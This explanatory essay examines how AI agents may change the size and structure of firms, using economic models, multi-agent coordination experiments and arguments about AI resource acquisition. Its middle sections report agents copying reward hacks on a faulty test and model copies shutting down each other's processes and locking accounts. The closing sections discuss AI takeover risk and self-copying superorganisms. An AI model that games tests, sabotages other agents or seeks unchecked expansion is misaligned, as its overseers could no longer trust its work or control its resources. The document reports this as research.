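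They also predict that a few enormous companies will run the layer that connects customers with specialists. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) explains where such companies would get their power, using the example of firms that sell complete AI products to professionals such as accountants and lawyers. Suppose a complete product sells for $80, while its components cost $60 separately and fitting them together costs another $30. Customers buy the complete product because the alternative costs $90. If a general-purpose agent can fit the components together for $5, that total falls to $65 and customers switch to the components.

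But the company that supplies the agent can now decide which components it uses, build its own substitutes, and learn from how customers use the rest. Open technical standards do not prevent any of this. A market full of small specialists could therefore depend on a few very large suppliers, and the average firm could shrink while the largest ones grew.

Hydari and Muzaffar see a limit to this unbundling, because some customers pay for someone to take responsibility. A company that needs an audit wants a licensed accountant to sign it and keep the evidence behind it. Hydari and Muzaffar think firms should keep that part of the work even if they hand the rest to somebody else's agent.

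### Directing more from the centre

The opposite prediction starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows things about the neighbourhood that nobody at a distant headquarters could know. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens if AI can record such knowledge and a headquarters can process all of it.

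Their model extends the property-rights theory of Grossman and Hart, in which people have more reason to put effort into a business if they own its assets. Take a chain with two cafés, each with its own manager. The managers and headquarters can all put effort into the business, for example by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat.

Two numbers determine who should own the cafés. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is how much a manager's extra effort is worth if she runs her own café alone, as a fraction of its worth when she works with headquarters. Central ownership is certainly better if

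λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, the model guarantees that central ownership is better only when coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Central ownership may still be better below that threshold.

This assumes that headquarters can run a café without the manager's knowledge. If nobody else can acquire that knowledge and the café is worthless without it, headquarters gains nothing from owning the building, and its ownership gives the manager less reason to learn. The managers should then own the cafés, as Hayek would have expected. If AI can extract the knowledge from sales records, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and the original condition applies again.

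Headquarters also has limited attention. If it can coordinate only K of the chain's N cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N – 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, this gives:

| Cafés headquarters can coordinate | λ must be more than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

If coordination makes effort 1.5 times as valuable, central ownership is sure to be better only when headquarters can coordinate at least 81 of the 100 cafés. AI that let headquarters coordinate more cafés could make central ownership the better choice.

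The model takes the number of cafés as given, so it explains who should own a group of businesses better than how large the group will become. It also leaves out garbled instructions and office politics. A chain that doubled in size would have to double its headquarters' capacity to keep the same position in the table.

Knowledge that can be sent to headquarters can also be sent elsewhere. For example, someone could sell an independent café a record of what the neighbourhood eats. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that headquarters' knowledge might also spread outwards and help local owners, but they think central control will still work better where the businesses depend heavily on one another. Firms have also avoided some outsourcing for fear of revealing their secrets to a supplier. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs suggest in *Transformative AI and Firms* that this reason for keeping work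 in-house may disappear if AI can uncover those secrets anyway.

### One firm in many industries

AI might also change how many industries a firm can work in. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that agents trained for one kind of work may be good at another. It might also become cheaper for one firm to maintain many different capabilities. A furniture company with a very good system for predicting demand could then move into groceries. Within a single industry, a firm can use the data its agents produce to improve them, and copy each improvement to all of them. The cost of additional output might then keep falling as the firm grows, whereas Coase expected the cost of organising more work to rise.

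Hadfield and Koh connect this to a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023), in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*. In the model, firms own scarce capabilities that help them compete in various markets. They can merge, split up or acquire unused capabilities, and an industry is stable when none of these moves would be profitable. The model gives a minimum and a maximum for the size of the largest firm, and both jump as markets come to value more of the same capabilities. In Hadfield and Koh's reading, falling organisational costs also push towards larger firms, and an economy of many specialised firms could suddenly become one where a few large firms operate across a vast range of industries.

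A standard result about random networks shows how a gradual change can have such a sudden effect. Suppose an economy has 1,000 markets, and two markets are linked if the same capability is valuable in both. If the links are random and each market has 0.5 links on average, the largest connected group usually contains about a dozen markets. With an average of 1.5 links, it contains about 580. A firm that expanded along these links would soon run out of markets in the first case, but could reach more than half of them in the second.

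All this depends on the capabilities being scarce. If every firm can rent the same AI, owning it gives nobody an advantage, and firms have less reason to merge to get it.

### AI in a knowledge hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) adds AI agents to Garicano's hierarchy, in which workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to a specialist. An agent can be a worker or a specialist. The model assumes that every firm can rent the same AI and that computing power is plentiful. Whether firms shrink or grow depends on how much the AI knows.

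An AI that knows about as much as an ordinary worker makes firms smaller. The best specialists stop helping people and supervise cheap AI workers instead, and the most knowledgeable human workers become specialists to replace them. These workers had asked the fewest questions. Those who remain ask more on average, so each specialist can help fewer of them.

An AI that knows as much as a specialist has the opposite effect. It replaces the least knowledgeable specialists, who become workers. These workers can solve most problems themselves, so whoever helps them can serve a larger group.

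The table uses the paper's example values. The share of problems people can solve alone is spread evenly from none to all, and answering a question takes half the time a worker spends on a job. Size means output in completed jobs, and the figures leave out people and AI agents working alone.

| | Smallest firm | Largest firm | Firms per 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 million |
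| AI that solves 42.5% of problems alone | 1.1 | 3.5 | 46.7 million |
| AI that solves 85% of problems alone | 1.7 | 13.3 | 29.3 million |

If an AI steadily improved from the second row to the third, firms would first shrink and then grow beyond their original size. The same AI might be basic in one occupation and advanced in another. Ide and Talamàs mention investment banks, where AI has taken over some of the junior analysts' work and the analysts now have less contact with senior partners. This fits the case of a basic AI, but it is only an anecdote.

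The largest firms by output in the last row each consist of one person who supervises AI workers. These firms are among the smallest by number of employees, so whether AI makes firms larger can depend on how size is measured.

The model allows only one specialist per firm, which is a serious restriction. As in Garicano's original version, an owner could hire a second specialist and build a second team. The model therefore explains how the team around one expert shrinks or grows, but not how many teams a single company would own.

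### What earlier information technology did

Computers and networks also lowered both of Coase's costs, and researchers have had decades to study the results. In 1994, Erik Brynjolfsson and other economists found that investment in information technology was associated with smaller firms. Later studies, including some of his own, link it to larger firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, but mostly in sales rather than number of employees.

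They also describe companies that used computers to take decisions away from local managers. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples, and the shop managers' job was to carry out these instructions.

In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite. By 1991 its system generated each store's orders automatically, and staff at headquarters decided what every store would stock. The same system gave suppliers live sales data. The technology therefore made it cheaper both to direct stores and to buy from outside suppliers. Walmart became an enormous retailer, but other firms still made most of what it sold. So information technology can make a firm larger without the firm taking on more stages of production.

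Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see rising concentration as further evidence for their view. In American retailing, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But Kwon and colleagues found that corporate concentration in the United States had been rising since the 1930s, long before firms had computers, so information technology cannot be the whole explanation. Ma and colleagues' international data better fit the pattern of sales growing without employment, since the largest firms gained a greater share of sales but not of workers.

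### Early evidence on AI

Examples of individual companies suggest that AI can reduce the number of people a business needs. The image-generation company Midjourney had an estimated $200 million in revenue with fewer than 40 employees, according to Klein and Wieczorek. That is more than $5 million per employee, compared with about $340,000 at Walmart. But some companies reached huge numbers of people with a small workforce well before modern AI agents. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and more than 450 million users when Facebook, a much larger firm, bought it in 2014.

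Chatterji and colleagues discuss OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's suggestion that one person might soon run a billion-dollar company. They add that anything one founder can build with AI, others can probably copy at very little cost, so a one-person company might produce a great deal without being worth much. Established firms, by contrast, have to rebuild complicated processes while still running them.

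The companies that develop the most advanced AI are large, except perhaps in headcount. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026, shows revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The loss is a poor measure of how the business is doing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes it to an accounting change in the value of the company's notes as its shares rose in value, and puts the company's cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

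Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. At that scale, revenue per employee would be a misleading measure of what a small staff can achieve, because much of the work depends on machines.

The best evidence for Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's mechanism comes from inside firms. Klein and Wieczorek cite a study in which AI tools raised workers' productivity by 14% on average and by 34% for novices, largely by spreading the methods of the best workers. AI can evidently capture some knowledge that used to stay in people's heads. But an independent firm could rent the same tool, so the result does not show that large firms gain more from it than small ones.

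Klarna, a payments company, has used OpenAI's models to automate the work of more than 700 customer service agents. If the rest of its business stayed the same, Klarna would have fewer employees and the same sales, and would pay more to a supplier. Economists who expect firms to buy more from outside could cite this as support, as could those who expect sales to grow without more employees.

The evidence so far does not clearly favour either prediction about AI. Earlier information technology gives some reason to expect firms with larger sales and relatively few employees, but both sides can accept that. They disagree about whether firms that adopt AI will buy a larger share of what they sell from other firms, and whether their local managers will lose authority to headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say researchers still have to test the second question.

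## Coordination costs measured in teams of AI agents

The AI agents a company assigns to a project may all be copies of one model. The copies earn no wages and have no careers to protect, so much of the shirking and lobbying that economists describe in large firms would seem to disappear. But the agents still have to divide the work, share their findings, and combine the results. Researchers have begun to measure these coordination costs by giving the same task to one agent and to several.

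### One agent or several on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers together without checking them. In a centralised team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks the results. Agents in a decentralised team debate as equals, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct contact between agents. The researchers tried these five arrangements with up to nine models on six sets of tasks, which made 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same computing budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

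The table shows the share of tasks that a single agent and two kinds of team completed.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web browsing | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, and independent teams did 70.0% worse at planning. Averaged over all tasks and types of team, teams did about as well as a single agent.

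Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to communication. A single agent can see everything it has read and done, but a team has to compress this into messages, which leave things out and use up part of the budget. In the planning game, one agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting them. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the materials and the crafting to three different agents, although the recipe was quick to find and every agent could already see the materials. On average, a single agent needed 7.2 turns per attempt and a centralised team 27.7, so the same budget allowed about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. Financial analysis suited teams better because one agent could read company filings while others followed regulation and operations.

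Teams tended to do worse than a single agent where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, presumably because teams had less room to improve on it. This rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software and command-line work. But the 45% figure is uncertain because it comes from dividing one statistical estimate by another, and the first is not clearly different from zero. The effect is also no longer statistically significant under the paper's stricter tests, since the data cover only six sets of tasks.

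In the study, errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones, where the coordinator could catch mistakes before combining the results. These figures estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused, rather than how many answers were wrong. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

Giving teams and single agents the same total budget made the comparison fair, but it left each agent in a team with a smaller budget than an agent working alone. A firm, by contrast, normally pays a full salary to each person it hires. The models tested are also old by now. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

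### How many agents are too many

Most of the teams in that study had no more than four agents. When Kim and colleagues tried up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped benefiting from added agents at a smaller team size.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of agents increased from one to eight. The agents took turns for three rounds, and each read the whole conversation before adding to it. Token use rose roughly with the square of the number of agents. Over three rounds, four agents make 12 contributions and read earlier ones 66 times in total, while eight agents make 24 and read earlier ones 276 times.

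Models can also do worse when a text is long, even if only one agent wrote it. To rule out length as the cause, Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length with neutral filler. One model still scored 61% on abstract algebra with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. This is weak evidence for a peak, because each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, and the drop from four agents to eight is four answers out of 51. The models were versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024, and the smaller versions did no better in teams than alone.

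The mythical man-month is the idea that adding people to a software project can slow it down. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested it with teams of one to 32 agents that built web applications such as a library catalogue. All the agents ran the model kimi-k2-turbo-preview. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which the paper calls the efficient size.

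This is a strange definition of efficiency. Suppose one agent uses a million tokens to build an application and eight agents use four million. Tokens per agent fall by half, but the total quadruples. In the study, total tokens kept rising with the number of agents, so a single agent used the fewest. Larger teams might still have been worthwhile if they built better applications or finished sooner, but tokens per agent don't measure quality or speed.

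### Newer models in larger teams

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which teams of 10 to 80 agents, running newer models, had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Larger teams got a smaller share of their proposed changes into the shared program, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts, but only by not editing one another's files. Sonnet 5 agents were the only ones that shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

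Another of these experiments measured how well a group pools its knowledge. Four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, but each agent also had private facts that together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17% to 36%. Better models can therefore greatly reduce this failure, but even the best one tested did not eliminate it.

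Coordination was less of a problem when the agents hardly depended on one another. Anthropic asked 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum to find security flaws in 15 software projects, and they found 266 using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked alone, each searching an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the team found were outside those assigned areas, and within them both groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

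### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a far larger team to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, speeds can grow without bound in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

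OpenAI gave separate groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so some tried to prove that the equations always behave well while others tried to prove the opposite. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later collected the most useful ideas and shared them between groups. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Its staff were doing the work of a firm's head office, deciding which divisions should get more resources.

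This kind of search is easy to divide because only one attempt has to succeed. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues' centralised teams sent one for roughly every 440 tokens, so OpenAI's agents produced about a hundred times as many tokens between messages. Each of OpenAI's agents also had a budget of millions of tokens.

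Even a search without coordination costs has diminishing returns. If each agent had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, 10,000 agents would have a 63% chance of success, and another 10,000 would raise it only to 86%. Copies of one model are also likely to have the same ideas. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on an early version of its game, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. OpenAI insisted on different approaches, which presumably reduced such duplication.

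OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That fits an estimate on Simon Willison's weblog of $15 million for all the problems OpenAI tried, based on public prices for its model GPT-6 Astra. At the same prices, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a smaller team, so it is unclear whether 1,000 agents would have found the proof for much less, or at all.

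### How machine checking divides the work

In Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, machine checking allowed the agents to work separately, whereas OpenAI had a computer check its proof only after the agents had found it. Mathematicians have had a proof of the theorem since 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days rewriting it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. They wrote 13 million lines and used about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

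Anthropic reports that its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

Suppose theorem A follows from theorems B and C. One agent can prove that A follows from them while two others prove B and C, and none of them has to read another's proof. The first agent needs only the exact statements of B and C, so leaving out their proofs loses nothing important. The agents don't have to trust each other either, because Lean rejects any proof with a gap. Williamson's control loss comes from small distortions that add up along a chain, and Lean stops distortions in the proofs at each step.

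The agents still had to coordinate their planning, because Lean checks proofs but not whether a statement is worth proving, and agents can waste days on a false one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a result another agent expected to finish in days depended on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months.

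In November, Anthropic repeated the project with a newer model and 1,000 agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens, without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. The comparison favors the larger team, which had a better model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The team's roughly 2 billion output tokens would cost about $80,000 at the price of $40 per million listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), not counting what the agents read.

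The team had one leader and 999 helpers. A firm of that size whose managers each supervised ten people would need four levels. The helpers claimed tasks and recorded finished work in a shared database, so the leader probably didn't have to deal with each of them in turn. Earlier, when about 100 agents shared one computer, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs. It solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine, much as the owner of a crowded chair factory can build more factories.

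A clear test can also help divide work outside mathematics. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. The compiler came to 100,000 lines and cost $20,000. Anyone can check whether it builds the Linux operating system, whereas there is no comparable test of whether a fantasy game is fun.

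Some of the measured coordination costs come from how companies currently organise agents, and may fall. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that the coding company Cursor got similar quality from a newer system of agents at a fraction of the older system's cost, mainly through better coordination. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that developers will train agents to cooperate instead of relying on written instructions. But companies have more reason to publicise successful teams than failed ones, so these accounts do not show how often large teams succeed.

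### Cheating that spreads between copies

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests used to check it was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the fault or accept failing the test.

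When agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. That rose to 94% when the team's shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. But in teams whose instructions mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work.

Catching cheating only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

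Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This is an agency cost, even though the agents in a team ran the same model under the same rules. They were supposed to write honest code, and many aimed to pass the test instead. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, one employee's shirking does not encourage another's, so the problem need not get worse as a firm grows, but contagious cheating could. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of cheating without seeing another agent cheat. The chance that at least one agent cheats is then about 10% in a team of ten and 63% in a team of 100. If all the agents can see each other's work, one cheater may be enough for cheating to spread.

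The agents may have copied a cheat because they took its acceptance as permission, or because it showed them code that worked. Both seem to matter. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. Copying was still common after the note, which is consistent with the second.

The experiments were also designed to tempt the agents to cheat. Every task had a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Copies of a model can therefore share good habits as well as bad ones.

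### Teams that last for days

Kaldor thought coordination stops being scarce when conditions stop changing. Anthropic's first Fermat project took 11 days, and its goal, a theorem, stayed the same throughout, but a company has to cope with new prices, rivals and customers for years. The game project was a little closer to a company's situation, because each agent's changes altered what the others had to build on, and it went much worse than the Fermat project.

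None of the teams owned anything, earned money or paid for its own computing. People chose the goals and supplied the machines. The experiments therefore could not measure hold-up, neglect of equipment or fights over next year's budget, because these problems arise only when teams have assets and keep operating over time.

The experiment that came closest to a property dispute was one in which Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. The copies didn't know about one another at first, but they soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to shut down one another's processes and lock one another's accounts. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Copies of the same model can evidently fight over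 an asset when their instructions conflict, much as division managers do. But each run lasted only four hours, too short to show whether a truce would hold for years.

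## Whether these limits would bind an AI agent that acquires resources

Experiments that last a few days cannot show how far an AI agent could expand if it kept what it earned. Firms have a much longer record, and they have stayed small relative to the economy even though nearly all want to grow. Perhaps an AI agent that sought resources would stay small too.

### The argument from corporations

The researcher Katja Grace made a version of this argument in 2022, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a danger of human extinction or something about as bad.) Grace took a common argument that AI will take control of the future and replaced "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, such as maximising revenue, that differ from what people in general want, and power helps with almost any of these goals. Corporations can also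 do things that no individual can. By this reasoning, they should end up controlling the future, with terrible results. Few people expect that, so the original argument seems to leave something out.

Grace expected defenders of the argument to reply that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, or that corporations are not smart or coherent enough. She wrote that the argument about AI would then have to include these points and apply to AI but not to corporations. A later list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, repeats the demand. This is a fair demand, but only for an explanation. Unless the same things would hold back both corporations and AI, the record of corporations is not evidence that AI will stay limited.

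A common reply is that a corporation has no clear way to become stronger than the rest of humanity. Even Walmart employs only a tiny fraction of humanity, and it can't make its workers much cleverer or get them all to want the same thing. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects to using corporations as the example, because the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company, and governments have built nuclear arsenals and caused enormous disasters. Governments may also be why companies seem harmless, since no government would let a company keep nuclear weapons or grow into a rival.

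If that is right, the record of firms partly reflects the fact that they live under stronger organisations, namely governments. It would be a poor guide to an AI agent that no government could restrain. But governments have had limits too, since none has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever.

### Wanting to expand and being able to

A firm can stop growing even if it still aims to grow. In the earlier example based on Coase's theory, the firm stopped at 80 transactions because the next would have been cheaper on the market. If the cost of organising rose by one cent per transaction instead of ten, the same firm would go on to 800. The fact that firms stop growing is therefore evidence that expansion often costs more than it brings in, but it is hardly any evidence that an AI agent would not want to expand.

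What an agent tries to do still depends on how difficult it is. Grace points out that controlling the world would help with almost any goal, even finding romance, but is so hard to achieve that trying makes no sense for most goals. She imagines AI systems that maximise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. In her scenario, people end up buying too much from Amazon, but murdering everyone never looks like the best strategy. Time also matters, because an agent whose goal will be settled within five years gains nothing from a fortune that takes a century to build.

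These are good reasons to doubt that every agent would try to acquire as much as possible. But they depend on expansion staying expensive and slow, and people who expect AI firms to be much larger than human ones deny that it will.

### Why copies might escape the limits

The argument that AI organisations could be much larger assumes that human traits cause the limits on firms and that copies of an AI lack those traits. Hadfield and Koh come close to asserting both when they write that the obstacles seem "intrinsic to humans but not to AI". People pass on information slowly and can't put everything they know into words, and most dislike work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to train them not to shirk.

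*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) explores what copying might make possible for emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. It describes a superorganism, a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. It could also teach thousands of copies by different methods and keep only the best. To keep copies loyal, it could test them in staged situations and delete each one before its aims had time to change.

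Shulman expected competition to favour such groups. If anyone can make another copy, emulations' wages fall until they just cover the cost of computing hardware. A group with even a modest productivity advantage could then outbid everyone else for the hardware.

Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, applies similar reasoning to companies staffed entirely by AI. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive, and a central version could absorb whatever the copies learned. Patel also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that the best companies do not reproduce until they have replaced all the others because companies consist of people and so cannot copy themselves. An AI company could copy itself, and the most successful ones would then spread much as successful organisms do.

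Patel was only 25% sure of this picture, and did not think it had to end in one giant firm. A company's internal plans can drift from what customers want, and profits and losses correct them. Patel also expected a worse conflict between such a company and its shareholders, because the managers would know everything while the shareholders would know no more than they do now.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) considers a company staffed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any job a person can. Dai argues that if every worker were an AGI that served the chief executive's aims, the company would avoid almost all the costs that come from conflicting values. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not run everything.

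One gain from merging would remain however large the organisation became. Suppose one monopolist makes chair frames for $20 each and another turns them into chairs at no cost beyond the price of the frame. Customers would take 100 chairs if they were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. As separate firms, the frame maker charges $60 for a frame and the chairmaker charges $80 for a chair, and they sell 20 chairs and earn $1,200 between them. If they merge and treat a frame as costing $20, they charge $60 for a chair, sell 40 and earn $1,600. The lower price also leaves customers better off.

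### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, the economist who imagined a dozen companies becoming divisions of one firm, replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepted that shared values help people coordinate, but thought they might not help much and could take a lot of resources to maintain. Organisms and organisations seem to share values closely only on a small scale. For example, a brain has more unified aims than a family or a species, and a firm has more unified aims than a nation.

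Hanson read Shulman as treating a mind's values like a small file that takes almost no resources to copy into every part of a large system. But a mind's values may be hard to separate from everything else it has learned. Copies that adapt to different work may develop different values, and finding and correcting the differences could take substantial resources. Even copies with identical values may coordinate badly.

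Frequent deletion prevents drift, but it also erases much of what the copies learn. Emulations that have adapted to different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one mind, so the superorganism has to keep restarting a generalist. Suppose a generalist completes 80 jobs of any kind a day and a specialist completes 100. If independent specialists lose 10% of their output to bargaining and contracts, each still completes 90, more than the superorganism's generalists. They fall behind only if they lose more than 20%.

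Hanson was also sceptical about breeding for loyalty. People have already adapted to loyal teams through long genetic and cultural evolution, so selecting for more loyalty would probably damage other traits, such as mental agility.

Property, contracts and trade can also provide most of the gains that Shulman described. An emulation could agree before its creation to run only as long as it can pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop strangers' copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights among copies of one person would cost little more. Hanson concluded that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's, but saw no reason for them to encompass a whole civilisation.

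Some of this applies less to AI agents than to emulations. Dai thinks copies of an AGI could specialise and probably still keep the same aims, because their developers would not be starting from a human mind. Nobody has shown that specialised copies would keep the same aims over long periods. There is better evidence for the objection that shared values do not guarantee coordination, since even the best groups of identical agents in Anthropic's experiments sometimes failed to pool what they knew.

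The argument about contracts shows that separate copies of an AI agent could do almost as well as a superorganism. That is reassuring if the worry is about one enormous organisation, but less so if the copies have the same goal and can pursue it just as well by trading with one another.

### The limits one at a time

| Limit on firms | What it depends on | Does copying remove it? | What remains |
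|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion between levels | Loss at each link and number of links | Partly | Delay in combining information; growing complexity |
| Incentive conflict | Members with aims of their own | Only if the copies share an outside aim | Copies that diverge; aims that training got wrong |
| Scarce managers | Talent tied to one person's time | Yes, for skills the AI has | Cost of computing power; rivals with the same AI |
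| Training time | Experience that passes slowly between people | Mostly | Construction; work that no copy has done before |
| Mortality | Debt, obsolescence and bad luck | Only for accidents to single copies | Faults that all copies share; better models |
| Outside limits | Demand, inputs, rivals and law | No | All of them |

#### Distortion and delay

In Williamson's model, copies of an agent that passed on every message exactly would face no limit, but even exact messages can arrive late. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) describes a firm whose staff share the same goal and pass on every number accurately. Head office must estimate its sales offices' total demand before deciding how much to produce. Staff can divide the addition among themselves, but each step takes time, and demand keeps changing while they work.

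Suppose each person can add two figures in a day and pass on the total. Combining the figures from 1,000 shops takes about 10 days, and combining those from a million takes about 20. The larger firm therefore acts on information twice as old. It can't solve this by copying what a small firm does in each division, because somebody still has to combine the divisions' forecasts. Van Zandt and Radner show that costs per unit can eventually rise for this reason, at least when the shops' demands are unrelated. When news about one shop helps predict demand at the others, a larger firm can have an advantage.

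AI agents might finish a round in a second, which would cut the delays to 10 and 20 seconds. If rivals also change their prices and products much faster, a 10-second delay may matter as much as a 10-day delay did. But doubling the number of shops adds only one round, so delay seems a fairly weak limit.

The economy's complexity may matter more. In Patel's interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discuss whether central planning would work after AGI. A central AI could be far larger than the agents it directs, whereas chief executives don't have bigger brains than their staff. But the economy it had to plan would also be larger and more complicated. Patel suggests that Apple, with its current computers, could perhaps run the economy of ancient Uruk but not today's. Erdil guesses that central planning would still not be the best arrangement.

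The obvious remedy is to let the parts decide more for themselves. A later model, in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, finds that this allows larger hierarchies but not unlimited ones, because delay and administrative costs eventually outweigh the benefit of having a top office. Removing that office splits up a firm, but copies of an AI agent that share an aim could split up and keep working toward it.

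#### Conflict between copies

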